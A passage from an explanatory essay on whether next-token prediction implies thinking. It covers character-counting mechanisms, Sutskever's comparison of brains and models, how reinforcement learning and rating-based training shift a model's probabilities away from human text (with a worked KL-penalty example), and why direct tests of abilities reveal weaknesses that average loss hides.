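Nobody programmed the model to count characters. It learned to during training because counting lowered its loss. The study therefore supports Alexander's view that next-token prediction can involve more than looking up which token usually follows the last one. But counting characters is a modest skill, and the researchers suggest that the mechanism was so clear because models do this task very well. The taxi and orbit experiments show that the same kind of training can also produce shortcuts that fail when conditions change.

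A follow-up paper, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), tested whether improving the curve would improve the behaviour. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to represent the character count on a more regular curve, without using the correct line breaks. The model's average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training it directly on correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6. The curve doesn't fully explain the improvement, because in a similar experiment on arithmetic, copying the improved representations into the original model had almost no effect. The training must have changed something else as well.

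### Do brains and language models learn alike?

Alexander calls predictive coding a very close but inexact analogue of next-token prediction, but Sutskever said he didn't think pretraining had a human analogue in Patel's interview of November 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on and knows much less, but Sutskever thinks teenagers know what they do know "much more deeply" and don't make the mistakes that models make. If prediction can lead to such different results, we learn little about what brains or language models can do by calling both predictors.

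Brains may also rely on more than prediction. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions evolved to help us judge how well things are going, and he isn't sure that a model could get that ability from pretraining. Children also act on the world and see what happens, whereas a model in pretraining only reads what others did.

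The training objective can also affect the finished system, as it did with the models that failed at planning in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Alexander can accept this, since he expects every system's strengths and weaknesses to depend on what it learned to predict. The objective is therefore evidence, though not conclusive, about what a system can do.

His argument also doesn't show that any language model thinks. Evolution produced both mathematicians and jellyfish, so we can't conclude that a system thinks just because the process that produced it can create thinking systems.

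### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between a model's probabilities and what people write. On a mathematics problem, the model may write thousands of steps before a program grades its solution, and no one compares those steps with what a person would have written.

Training on people's ratings has a similar effect. In a common version, developers reward highly rated answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. If p(a) is the earlier probability of an answer a, s(a) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal new probability is

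q(a) = p(a) e^(s(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose people answer a certain question carelessly 90% of the time and carefully 10% of the time, and e^(s/β) is 50 times as large for the careful answer. Its probability rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 85%.

The 85% reflects how much the raters prefer careful answers. The estimate of how often people answer carefully remains 10%. The earlier predictions still matter, because an answer that people almost never give stays rare unless its score is very high.

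Tests on ordinary text show this change. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) compared models before and after the later stages of training and found that those stages made them worse at predicting the next token. The decline was greater for recent models with more elaborate training, including several stages of reinforcement learning. The developer of Seed-OSS-36B, for example, has released versions from before and after these stages. The paper's scores imply that the loss rose from about 2.6 bits per token in the earlier version to 3.2 in the later one. The later version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may not have caused the whole increase.

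The argument from prediction therefore applies most directly to base models. Their probabilities estimate what the people who wrote the training text would write next, and the better the estimates, the closer the model comes to meeting the argument's first premise. Chatbot developers deliberately move the probabilities away from what people would write, so it is wrong to say that a chatbot only predicts text. Its answers may be better or worse than a typical person's, and we can't determine which from the argument.

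A chatbot can still predict people when asked, as Claude did with survey answers. But its prediction is then in the text it writes, and its token probabilities no longer have to match anyone's behaviour.

Companies may now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Sutskever told Patel that they did, judging by posts on Twitter. That is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, since each attempt at a long problem takes a lot of computation and teaches the model relatively little. Pretraining still matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues note that a base model's loss remains a reliable early sign of how well the finished model will perform.

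### Testing the abilities themselves

We can test whether a model can do arithmetic by giving it sums. Todd and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,074 questions of the form "What month is four months after June?" The model was always right when the answer fell within the same year, but its accuracy soon dropped once the count passed December, and it answered only 36.3% of all the questions correctly. A person who can answer the easy questions can usually answer the others by counting further. The model's average loss on web text would not have revealed this weakness, because such questions are rare there. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how today's largest models would do, but the same test would work on them.

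Testing an ability directly can also reveal damage that a model's average loss doesn't show. Developers often shrink a model to run on cheaper hardware, then check its loss on general text. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested models shrunk in several ways on financial tasks. A model shrunk with one method, GPTQ, predicted Wikipedia text better than the same model shrunk with another, AWQ, but was consistently worse at answering questions about numbers. A third method preserved most of the model's ability to classify texts but little of its ability to work with numbers.

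Test scores can mislead as well. Sutskever told Patel that models were doing very well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, it brings back the first one. Models released since may not do this, but the gap he described could appear in any system that developers have trained with particular tests in mind.

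Sutskever suspected that models do better on tests than in practical use partly because companies, wanting good results at release, choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel expected the second student to have the better career. The second student is also more intelligent by Chollet's measure, which rates a system by how efficiently it learns, although a competition might rank the first one higher.

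A test is therefore more convincing if it resembles the work and the developers could not have prepared for it. To find out whether a model could take over some of the physicist's calculations, she could give it problems from her unpublished notebooks and check its solutions. The model wouldn't need to predict what she had written, so a correct solution that she would never have thought of would still count in its favour.
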